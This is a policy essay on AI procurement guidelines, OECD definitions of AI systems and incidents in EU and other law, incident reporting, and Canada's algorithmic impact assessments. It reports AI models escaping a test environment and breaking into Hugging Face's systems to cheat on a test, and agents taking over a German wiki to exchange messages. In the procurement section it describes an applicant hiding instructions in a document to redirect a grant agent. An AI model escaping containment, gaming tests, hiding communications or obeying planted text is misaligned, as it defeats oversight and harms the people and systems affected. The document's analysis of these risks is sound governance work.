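In 2019 the World Economic Forum announced pilots with the UK, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia. The Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022) lists pilots and other uses in the UK, Bahrain, the Emirates and India, and two in Brazil, but none in Colombia. It adds that the Forum's partner centres in Israel and Japan were exploring the toolkit.

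The list of pilot countries shows which governments worked with the guidelines more than which adopted them. Officials from Bahrain's e-government authority and economic development board contributed to the toolkit, as did staff of Dubai's electricity and water utility, so people in both countries knew the text well. But a pilot can be a single purchase, and it creates no rule unless a ministry then issues one.

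Brazil is the best-documented case outside the UK. The Forum's partner centre there ran two pilots in 2021, each with a different buyer. Metrô de São Paulo, which carries over five million passengers a day, wanted a system that would use cameras and sensors on trains to predict when the track needed maintenance. Hospital das Clínicas, the largest health complex in Brazil, wanted to connect more than 60 separate computer systems so it could use its own data.

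Metrô used the guidelines on describing the problem, building a mixed team, engaging the market and including relevant law. It chose the *encomenda tecnológica*, a Brazilian procedure for buying technology that does not yet exist, in which the supplier first develops a prototype. An independent board of specialists assessed the risks and helped narrow the knowledge gap between buyer and supplier. The Forum also credits the project with the first algorithmic impact assessment in Brazil, which the country's national AI strategy had recommended. This result is specific and can be checked. It came from a low-risk use, since a false alarm about a rail leads to an inspection and does not deny anyone a benefit.

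The hospital concentrated on access to data, data quality and accountability. Before it could consider buying much AI, it had to reorganise departments and build a platform to connect its systems and anonymise records. The Forum concluded that governments need a "phase zero", in which they check their equipment, data, staff and institutions before any purchase. It acknowledged that its original guideline on data only began that discussion. The Brazilian pilots are fairly good evidence for Sanchez-Graells's 2019 criticism that the guidelines assumed more competence than most public bodies had.

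The gap is larger in poorer countries. On a 2021 index of government readiness for AI, Latin America and the Caribbean scored about 41 out of 100 and sub-Saharan Africa about 32, compared with 83 for North America. Local officials and other participants told the Brazilian centre that cities were much less likely to adopt AI than the state or federal governments. The toolkit is meant to help inexperienced buyers, so it is of limited use if they need experience to apply it.

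After the pilots, the Brazilian centre gathered people from government, industry, civil society and universities to write a guide adapted to Brazilian law. São Paulo's state attorney-general co-signed the foreword to the Forum's paper, so the work had official support. But the guide is advice from a Forum partner, and Brazilian buyers have no duty to follow it unless a public authority adopts it.

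The Forum says in the paper's foreword that the toolkit has been "successfully implemented globally", but says in the introduction that more evidence is needed that it shapes the market towards safe and ethical AI. The second assessment is more believable, because the same paper proposes a set of indicators for measuring the toolkit's success. The Forum was still choosing those indicators two years after launch, so it could not yet know how well the programme had done.

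The paper also shows that purchasing guidelines, however well drafted, do not cover AI systems that governments build themselves or obtain through non-commercial partnerships. Of 44 AI tools in use in the Brazilian public sector in 2020, public bodies had developed at least 33, and another five came from non-commercial partnerships with universities and research institutes. At most six were ordinary purchases. In the United States, too, more than half of the federal AI uses in one survey were developed in-house. The Forum recommended extending the same safeguards to such systems, and added that in-house tools may get less outside scrutiny than purchased ones. The share of purchased tools may have grown since, as departments can now rent powerful general models that few of them could build.

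### Buying an AI agent under the 2020 guidelines

Suppose a British government department wants an AI agent in 2026 to help with a backlog of applications for a hardship grant. The agent runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. It reads each application, looks up the applicant's records, requests missing documents, recommends a decision and drafts the decision letter. The supplier offers it as a service hosted on the supplier's own servers.

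The planning stage works reasonably well, and its advice hasn't aged much. The department describes the backlog without assuming that AI is the answer. It assembles a team, examines its data and begins an impact assessment with points at which it can stop the project. In doing so, a sensible team would discover that old decisions contain mistakes and that some applicants write poor English.

Difficulties begin when the department drafts its questions to suppliers. Under the guidelines, it should ask how the supplier selects variables. Someone building a traditional scoring model decides whether to include income or age, but a language model takes in whole documents, and nobody chooses variables in that sense. The department should also ask whether the model uses supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning, though the usual answer is a combination. The guidelines' question about where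 the training data came from is still a good one, but a supplier that has built its agent on another company's model may not know.

The Forum also advises buyers to avoid black-box algorithms. It gives neural networks as its example, so on a strict reading the department could not buy any language model. Under the looser British wording, buyers should "avoid relying on" black boxes and encourage methods that let the team understand the results. An agent could easily appear to pass this test by generating a clear explanation of why it recommends refusal, but that explanation need not describe what actually led to the recommendation. The rule gives little protection in this case if a fluent explanation is enough to satisfy it.

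The workbook has a more exact test, a risk matrix based on how much the buyer needs to know about the processing and how much of the data can be held outside government. Software on the supplier's servers fits only one of the nine boxes, where outside hosting is acceptable and the buyer does not need to know how the system processes the data. A department deciding on hardship grants does need to know, because the workbook treats social assistance as an area of intense public scrutiny and calls for human validation of outputs behind critical decisions about services. The matrix would steer the department towards a custom or open-source system, perhaps with some commercial parts. That would give the department more control over where the system runs and when it changes, but it would not make a language model explainable, because the department could have a copy of the neural network without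 understanding how it works.

A careful department would therefore ask for a process it can check instead of a transparent model. The guidelines partly support this. They recommend logs that allow an end-to-end audit. For an agent, the log should record every file it opens, message it sends and change it makes. The guidelines also recommend continued testing, which could mean running the agent on several hundred old cases with known correct outcomes, and repeating this whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. They also recommend revisiting the impact assessment after any substantial change to the design.

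The department would have to write other terms itself. Applicants need a way to appeal to a person who has not simply approved the agent's recommendation. The agent should have permission to read only the records it needs, and no power to issue a payment. Somebody must be able to switch it off. Without these terms, the main safeguard is the caseworker who signs off each recommendation, and the Forum warned in 2022 that human oversight can bring risks. A caseworker who has to approve a hundred recommendations in a morning may stop reading them.

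Security is another gap. An applicant could hide text in an uploaded document that instructs the agent to recommend approval or to send out another person's records. The British guidelines call for "robust and proportionate" security but give no further detail. The workbook is better because it calls for suppliers to describe how someone could attack or abuse the system, and for human operators to be able to interrupt it. It was written with earlier kinds of machine learning in mind, but the clause on interruption is the closest either the government or the Forum came in 2020 to addressing how to keep control of an agent.

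The guidelines offer almost nothing on advanced-AI risks more broadly. They contain no test for whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and no advice on an AI agent that works around its restrictions. A purchasing department could hardly run such tests alone. It could ask for the developer's test results, but nothing in the 2020 text would prompt it to.

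## OECD definitions of AI systems and AI incidents in law

The OECD's definition of an AI system, about fifty words long, has gone further into law than the rest of its work. A company cannot ignore a definition in a statute the way a purchasing officer can ignore a guideline, because the definition determines whether the statute applies to the company's software.

The definition comes from the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI, whose ten points are usually known as the OECD AI Principles. Five are for organisations that build or run AI systems, and cover shared benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five advise governments on matters such as research funding and skills. All ten use "should", and legislators have seldom turned them directly into duties. Under one principle, for instance, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge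 its output, the safeguard missing from the British purchasing guidelines. The EU's legislators took the definition in their AI Act from the OECD, but they credited the Act's ethical principles to a group of experts that the European Commission had appointed.

### Six versions of the definition

| Text | Objectives | From input to output | Outputs named | Autonomy and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
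| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined" | Not mentioned | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| US National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | "human-defined" | Builds models "in an automated manner" and draws inferences from them | The same three | Not mentioned |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | Adds content | Systems "vary" in both |
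| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | The same four | Keeps the OECD's 2019 phrase; a system "may" adapt |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | "infers" how to generate outputs | The same four | Systems "vary" in both |
| California SB 53, 2025 | "explicit or implicit" | Can "infer" how to generate outputs | None; any output counts | "varies in its level of autonomy"; adaptation not mentioned |

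The US Congress adopted the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system early, in a 2020 statute that mostly organises federal research. The statute repeats the definition almost word for word, then adds a sentence on perceiving surroundings and building models. OECD delegates had cut that sentence from the expert group's paper, so somebody in Congress must have worked from the experts' version or a text derived from it.

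In the experts' version, the models could be built automatically or by hand, but Congress kept only "in an automated manner". The owner of a program whose rules a person wrote in full therefore has a good argument that the American definition excludes it, although the experts meant to include such programs.

"Human-defined objectives" is the phrase that has aged worst. It suggests that a person states a goal and the machine pursues it, which describes a chess program well but a large language model poorly. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing, and they may not know what objectives are implicit in the text. The OECD's *What is AI* distinguishes four kinds of objective, which can overlap:

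- The developer writes the objective into the system, as in a game-playing program.
- The objective is implicit in hand-written rules. A rule to stop at red lights serves the aim of avoiding accidents without mentioning it.
- The objective is implicit in the training data.
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, and the system learns it from people's reactions.

On 8 November 2023, OECD countries changed the description of objectives in their definition of an AI system from "human-defined" to "explicit or implicit". The OECD still holds that the objectives of any system trace back to a human who started its development. The older wording gives a company a weak argument that a system pursuing a goal nobody set is not AI, and the newer wording removes that argument. The argument remains available in American federal law, where President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and President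 Trump's of January 2025 both used the 2020 definition, which contains the older wording.

The OECD made three other changes to its definition in 2023. It added a reference to inference, which separates AI from software that only stores or displays information. It also added "content" as a type of output, which covers generated text and images that lawyers would otherwise have to treat as predictions. Finally, an output now only has to be able to influence an environment, so a system still counts as AI if nobody follows its recommendations.

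The phrase "varying levels" of autonomy was ambiguous. It could mean that AI systems differ from one another or that a single system can move between levels. The OECD reworded it so that only the first meaning remains. The EU kept the old phrase and gave it more legal weight. In the OECD's text, autonomy appears in a separate sentence that describes AI systems in general and excludes nothing. In the EU's text, it is one of seven elements of the definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat it as a necessary condition. A program that turns a person's typed input into a recommendation without further help meets this condition, and only systems that people operate entirely by hand do not. Adaptation after release is optional in the EU definition because of the word "may".

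The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the OECD's 2023 definition almost unchanged in its AI treaty, and the treaty's explanatory report credits the OECD. But the report also distinguishes AI from simpler software that runs on rules written only by people. That distinction comes from the EU's AI Act and is not in the OECD's definition, so the treaty's definition may be narrower than the OECD's despite the nearly identical wording.

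California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, restores an ambiguity that the OECD had removed. Read literally, the phrase "varies in its level of autonomy" covers only systems whose own autonomy changes, which would exclude most software. This probably makes no practical difference, because the law's main duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model.

### Borrowing in both directions

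The European Commission's 2021 proposal drew partly on the OECD's wording. It covered software made with any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning, logic-based methods and ordinary statistics. In the European Parliament, left-of-centre groups wanted a broad definition and conservatives a narrower one. In March 2023 the groups settled on a text close to the OECD's, according to Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*. The OECD's wording probably appealed to them partly because neither side had written it. They also put the definition in an article of the law, so the Commission could not later change it by updating the list.

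Parliament's text already contained "explicit or implicit objectives" and used "physical" where the OECD's text still used "real". Eight months later the OECD made the same two changes. The dates suggest that the OECD borrowed from Parliament, but European governments had officials working on both texts, so the changes could have started in either place.

The OECD changed its definition of an AI system six months before it revised the rest of the Recommendation, partly because lawmakers in the EU and Japan needed a settled text. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the new wording. The EU's final definition combines the new clause on inference with the OECD's 2019 phrase on autonomy and the wording on objectives that Parliament had already used.

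Most of these borrowers copied the words into their own texts, so later OECD revisions do not change their laws. The United States agreed to the 2023 revision as an OECD member, yet its federal statute still has the 2019 wording. If the OECD revises the definition again, each legislature will have to decide whether to follow. The compatibility that made borrowing attractive may decline with each revision.

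### What the EU excludes

The EU narrowed the definition in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out operations under rules that people have written. The Commission then tried to explain where the line falls. It published a draft of its guidelines on 6 February 2025, days after the definition took effect, and adopted them formally on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The Commission placed four groups of software outside the definition:

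- programs that speed up established mathematical methods, such as a learned component inside a weather simulation
- basic data processing, such as a database search or a chart of sales by region
- classical heuristics, which are fixed rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer
- simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Commission's example of a classical heuristic, which it does not count as AI, is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula. That describes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But the OECD uses Deep Blue to show that a system can reason in complex ways about rules its engineers supplied. The Commission's own guidelines also list search methods among the techniques that make software AI. A developer of route-planning software could therefore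 find support for arguing that it is AI or that it isn't.

Critics noticed such problems at once. Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says that the examples follow no obvious logic and that the Commission magnified the contradictions in recital 12. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected the day after the guidelines were published, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* promises updates to the guidelines as practical experience accumulates.

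### Three ways to decide on a loan

The EU's AI Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. A company that supplies a European bank with software to decide on personal loans will therefore face duties on testing, documentation and human oversight once the high-risk rules apply, but only if the software is an AI system.

The simplest option is a rule engine. A credit officer writes rules such as "refuse anyone who has missed more than three payments this year", and the program applies them. The OECD's explanation covers hand-built systems that reason from human knowledge, so a sophisticated rule engine counts, and a basic one might. The EU definition excludes the basic version. It probably includes a version that chains hundreds of rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down, because the Commission treats early medical expert systems, which worked that way, as AI.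 The guidelines set no threshold at which a growing list of rules becomes such a system. A program with only hand-written rules probably falls outside the American statute's definition, since it does not build a model automatically.

A logistic regression is a statistical method that many lenders use. It estimates the probability *p* that a borrower will default from a weighted sum *z* of facts about the borrower:

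*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For example, *z* might be −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2 × (share of income spent on debt). An applicant with three missed payments who spends half their income on debt has a *z* of 0.4 and a default probability of about 60%. If the same applicant had missed no payments, *z* would be −2 and the probability would be about 12%. This is a simple form of machine learning because the software works out the weights from past loans, although people choose which facts to include.

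The regression fits the OECD's definition, the American one and the wording of the EU's article. But the Commission's guidelines mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in the passage on what is excluded, on the ground that such methods do not go beyond basic data processing. The sentence is badly worded and could exclude either every logistic regression or only software that speeds up mathematical optimisation. The narrow reading fits the heading and the surrounding examples better. It also fits the Commission's inclusion of spam filters and fraud detectors trained on labelled examples, because engineers often build these with logistic regression. Bertuzzi (2025) took the broad reading in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reporting that the Commission had excluded systems based on the method and had done so on request. A lender that relies on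 the broad reading is taking a legal risk.

The broad reading would also make the law depend on technique instead of consequences. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan loses the same loan whether the bank used a regression or a neural network. The OECD explains more carefully that a simple system can still be risky, though its safety may be easier to check. That is a reason to test simple systems more lightly, but a weak reason not to test them at all, although data-protection and consumer-credit laws would still cover the bank.

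The third option is an autonomous agent built on a language model, like the one for hardship grants. An employee tells it to clear the day's applications, and it chooses its own steps and makes the decisions itself. All six versions of the definition cover it. Even "human-defined objectives" fits well enough, because a person set the task, though not the steps. But the label doesn't show what sets the agent apart. The agent is high-risk because it decides on loans, and a small neural network that only produces a score would be high-risk for the same reason.

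### From the OECD's AI incidents to Article 73

The OECD's definitions of AI incidents have followed an even more circular route. In January 2023, the OECD set up an expert group on incidents, with a Commission official among the co-chairs. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the resulting terms. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A serious incident involves graver harm, such as a death, and a disaster is a serious incident that may exceed a community's ability to cope.

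Perset and Aranda aligned "serious incident" with the EU's draft Act and reprinted the draft definition in an annex. The European Parliament had adopted that text on 13 March 2024, and the OECD's digital policy committee approved the paper the next day. Eighteen months later the Commission drafted guidance on Article 73 of the Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the OECD's definitions in full, so the EU was partly citing its own wording. The European Commission's announcement of the guidance, *AI Act* (2025), presents alignment with the OECD's incident work as an aim.

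| | OECD serious incident | EU Act, as the draft guidance reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Development, use or malfunction of any AI system | Incident or malfunction of a high-risk system |
| Misuse | All misuse, including deliberate misuse | Only misuse the supplier could reasonably foresee |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person |
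| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | The same |
| Rights | Serious breach of human, labour or intellectual property rights | Large-scale breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The Act's clause on rights does not contain the word "serious", but the Commission's draft interprets it as if it did. The draft also goes further than the OECD by requiring a significant interference with rights "on a large scale". Under this reading, a supplier must report a hiring tool that excludes a whole ethnic group, but apparently not one that rejects a single candidate because of her ethnicity. The Commission feared that authorities would otherwise receive many reports they had no reason to act on. This is a real concern, but a supplier may discover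 that discrimination is widespread only by collecting cases that look isolated. The OECD's definition refers to a "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one.

The missing references to labour and intellectual property matter less than the table suggests, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and several rights of workers. The omission of "communities" may matter more, because the OECD counted harm to democratic processes as harm to communities for countries that do not class elections as critical infrastructure.

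Both texts require a disruption of infrastructure to be irreversible, which excludes many disruptions. Suppose a faulty AI system shuts down a regional hospital network for two days and doctors postpone operations, but engineers restore the network and no patient suffers serious harm. The disruption is grave, but it does not count under this heading because it is reversible. The Commission's examples of irreversible harm include patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a power substation that takes years to replace. A supplier that is still unsure when the deadline arrives should file an initial report.

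EU law adds deadlines, which the OECD's definitions lack. A supplier must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several countries. An organisation using the system should alert the supplier within 24 hours. The supplier must investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities.

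Overlap with other laws narrows the duty further. Operators of energy, water and transport networks already report disruptions under EU laws on cybersecurity and resilience, so for AI that helps run those networks, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft gives the example of a system that cuts power to poorer areas first because it ranks customers by a proxy for household income. If the same system blacked out a whole city, the operator would report it to the authorities under the other laws, whose forms may not require a description of what the AI did.

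Article 73 has no record of use. The Commission published the guidance only as a draft, in September 2025, when it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. In June 2026 the EU's member governments gave final approval to amendments that simplify the Act and postpone its main high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

### Reports, near misses and an escape

The OECD's second contribution is a reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible questions from four sources, among them an independent incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept ten questions that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory:

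1. a title
2. a description
3. how the AI system contributed
4. who is submitting the report
5. supporting material
6. the severity, from hazard to disaster
7. the type of harm.

The form makes the names of the system and the company that made it optional. This suits a public database, because people refused a benefit by an algorithm often do not know whose algorithm it was, but it would work poorly for a regulator that has to order a repair. Perset and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested that other users of the form could make more questions compulsory.

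The form has a place for hazards, and the OECD counts near misses as hazards. In a typical near miss, a triage system ranks a very ill patient as low-risk, and a nurse notices and corrects the error. The supplier learns of a fault that could kill someone in another hospital, but Article 73 does not require a report, because no harm occurred. The Commission's draft explains the OECD's term "AI hazard" but attaches no duty to it, and notes that the Act does not require reports even of ordinary incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to other industries that collect reports of near misses. The argument for collecting them is that they reveal the same faults as accidents before anyone is hurt. The objection is that AI systems constantly make harmless mistakes, so a badly drafted duty would produce too many trivial reports for the serious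 ones to be noticed.

Article 55 imposes a separate duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission's template for those reports has questions about patterns, including data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But a supplier has to complete the template only after a serious incident, not after a near miss alone.

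In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor, classes this as an incident. The entry is partly AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view, but the classification fits the OECD's definition, which covers harm during development.

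Article 73 would not have applied, because it covers high-risk systems on sale and these were general-purpose models under test. OpenAI did inform the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had a duty to report the breach, but that companies may have no such duty in future cases. By October the Commission was investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

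If a firewall had stopped the models at the last moment, the OECD would still have had a term for the event, but EU law probably wouldn't have required anyone to report it. Yet an attempted escape is among the most useful warnings a regulator could receive about loss of human control.

Another weakness is that Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but, unlike Article 73, sets no number of days. OpenAI also filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

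### Why the EU also needed a computing threshold

The definition of an AI system deliberately covers both a spam filter and an agent that can break into a company's network. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The EU chose which systems should face them mainly by use, such as lending or hiring. This does not work for a general-purpose model, which can both draft letters and search for software flaws.

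Legislators therefore created a separate category for general-purpose models and a numerical test for the most capable. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and its developer then has extra duties. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion values would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is above it.

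This test did not come from the OECD's definition, which contains no measure of ability or danger. It is useful mainly because a developer can calculate a model's training computation before training is finished, but can't measure its abilities until it exists. Computation is an imperfect measure of ability, though, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it, and a developer can make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time to work on each problem. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and letting developers argue that a model above it is not especially dangerous.

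The focus on systems also left a gap in the rules on incidents. The Act defines a serious incident only for an AI system, and a model is just one component of a system. The Commission has had to use separate guidelines, a code of practice and a reporting template to explain how the term applies to the most capable models. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026), less than two weeks after news of the Hugging Face breach.

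## Impact assessments in Canada and at the Council of Europe

An impact assessment is a structured review of whom an AI system could harm and how. The British purchasing guidelines advise buyers to carry one out. Canada requires one from federal departments that automate decisions about people, while the Council of Europe has published an optional method for governments. In both cases, a research institute had already proposed a method.

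### How far Canada drew on AI Now

The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published its method in April 2018. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, based it partly on the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies have to write. A public agency would proceed as follows:

1. Before acquiring a system, the agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, describes the system, assesses it for errors, bias and harm to communities, and plans how outside researchers will examine it.
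2. The public comments on these documents.
3. If the agency has hidden a system or assessed it badly and refuses to correct this, people can go to an oversight body or to court.
4. The agency repeats the assessment on a schedule, such as every two years, with new chances to comment and object.

The method covers gifts as well as purchases. The New Orleans police received software for free from the data-analysis company Palantir, so the city council was less likely to notice it.

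Canadian officials were drafting their own tool in the same year. Corriveau, in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, described the draft while advising the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the federal government. Some of the wording is close to AI Now's. AI Now wanted agencies to have more capacity to evaluate their systems and anticipate problems such as "due process violations". Corriveau's first goal was more capacity to evaluate such systems, including for "potential procedural fairness violations". Procedural fairness is roughly the Canadian equivalent of American due process.

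The shared name, the dates and the wording make it likely that the Canadian team had read AI Now's work. But Corriveau does not mention the institute, and the Secretariat credits only unnamed public institutions, academics and civil society groups. Both teams could also have drawn on older privacy and environmental assessments. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Wyoming, which openly credited TeachAI. It also concerns only the aims, because AI Now's method lacks the points and levels that the Canadian tool depends on.

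### From answers to an impact level

A department fills in the questionnaire when it starts designing a system and again before launch. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk add points to the system's score, and 41 about safeguards can lower it.

The Government of Canada has published an assessment of a machine-learning model for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. The model picks out the cases that matter most to claimants or to the programme so that officers can deal with them first. Suppose a department builds a similar model for another benefit. The scores in the last column are invented, but the other figures come from the current tool.

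| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The raw score is 92 / 169, or 54%, which puts the model at level III. The questions about safeguards are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of them, which in practice means 62 points, has 15% taken off its raw score:

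0.85 × 92 = 78.2, and 78.2 / 169 = 46%

The model is now at level II. The level determines most of the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, shown here as they stood in the 2023 version:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | One expert or group | Two experts or groups | Two experts or groups |
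| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, published | General, published | Also to each person refused | Also to each person refused |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

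Some duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring results, consulting lawyers and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

The discount applies in full or not at all. With 61 points for safeguards, the model in the example stays at level III, where a person has to make the final decision on each case, but with 62 the system may decide without one. An official who is a point short therefore has a strong reason to go back and interpret the questions generously, although any set of levels needs cut-offs and the discount can never lower a system by more than one level.

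Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points, so a department can score zero on it and still qualify for the discount. In 2018, Corriveau called scoring the team's greatest challenge. The team had by then tried two methods and found neither optimal.

### What Canada left out

| AI Now's proposal | Canada's requirement |
|---|---|
| Disclosure before the agency acquires a system | Publication of the final assessment before launch |
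| A period for public comment | None; the questionnaire asks whom the department consulted |
| Continuing access for outside researchers | Expert review before launch, from level II up |
| A way to challenge the assessment itself | A way to challenge a decision about oneself |
| Regular renewal, with new public comment | Regular review, at intervals the department chooses |

The most serious losses are in the third and fourth rows. A department that refuses a Canadian's application must tell the applicant about any available way to contest the refusal, which is more than the British purchasing guidelines offer. But the directive gives outsiders, such as a charity, no procedure for arguing that the department should have rated the system at level III instead of level II. AI Now's proposal would have let the charity object, and perhaps stop the system before anyone was refused.

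Outside review is also narrower than AI Now intended. The department chooses the experts, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires them to hold or be able to obtain the appropriate security clearance. They may come from advocacy groups or trade unions, and the guide recommends involving affected groups where possible. The department must then publish the review or a plain-language summary. The review can catch mistakes before launch, but independent researchers who later suspect bias have no right to examine the system.

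The timing also makes public criticism less useful. Someone who reads an assessment shortly before launch can still object, but by then the department has usually paid for the system and is unlikely to abandon it. Corriveau's goals in 2018 included a mechanism for public consultation and external review, but these plans were scaled back between the draft and the directive.

Canada kept AI Now's idea that vendors should waive trade secrecy over information needed for accountability. The directive requires departments to retain the right to test a supplier's software and to let outside parties audit it when necessary. Suppliers therefore cannot cite commercial confidentiality to refuse an official audit, although nobody outside government can demand one.

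In other respects, the Canadian rule is stronger than its probable source. AI Now left each agency to work out its own remedies, while Canada sets fixed duties for each level and can require a person to make the decision. The directive is also a mandatory internal policy, backed by the Treasury Board's powers over departments.

AI Now had warned that agencies could treat assessments as a box to tick and forget. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes the Canadian tool as "checklist-style". A checklist lets outsiders compare departments and gives busy officials something they can finish. Its weakness is that the officials who want the system also choose the answers.

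### Whether departments comply

Departments were slow to comply. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems developed or bought after April 2020. Borthwick (2021) reported in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* that departments had submitted one assessment by February 2021, and that it came from the Treasury Board itself. Redden and McKelvey later counted 18. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, lists the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police among the users of the process. The Secretariat's team told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved, but it was judging its own programme.

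In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 departments and agencies. The 18 assessments cannot fairly be compared with that total, because the two counts come from different times and the register includes systems still in development and many that make no decisions about people.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole register in *Bureaucratic Silences* and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. That figure doesn't show how many needed an assessment, because the directive also covers some internal systems, such as a program that gives an officer scores for applicants. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, officials assembled the register from existing sources, including the published assessments, so it is not an independent check on them. A system that a department never reported anywhere could be missing from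 both.

Das and colleagues mainly criticize the register for presenting AI as reliable equipment. It describes what systems can do but seldom how much discretion officials keep, what training they receive or how they deal with uncertain results. The researchers call the outcome "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries and not the systems in use, so departments may address these matters without recording them in the register. But a claimant couldn't tell either, since the entries are what the public can read.

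The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own reviews suggest that it had trouble enforcing the directive. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* recommended that departments publish assessments before a system goes live, and the 2023 version of the directive requires this. To "increase and verify" compliance, the *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would then publish a yearly overview. If adopted in full, these proposals would create the first routine check on departments that ignore the rule.

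In the fourth review, staff also wanted to require public notice even at level I, make departments record complaints and cases where officials overrule the system, and define unacceptable uses, such as policing based only on a predicted crime score. But they wanted to end the duty to release government-owned source code, because no other federal rule still required it.

The revised directive dates from 24 June 2025. Some of the changes clearly survived, since the tool's current instructions call for officials to approve updated assessments and cite a second reporting clause by the number staff had proposed for the compliance summary. The questionnaire has grown from 85 questions in 2024 to 106. Systems older than the revision had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which a consultancy publishes. The revised rules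 have therefore applied to older systems for less than six months, which is too short to judge them.

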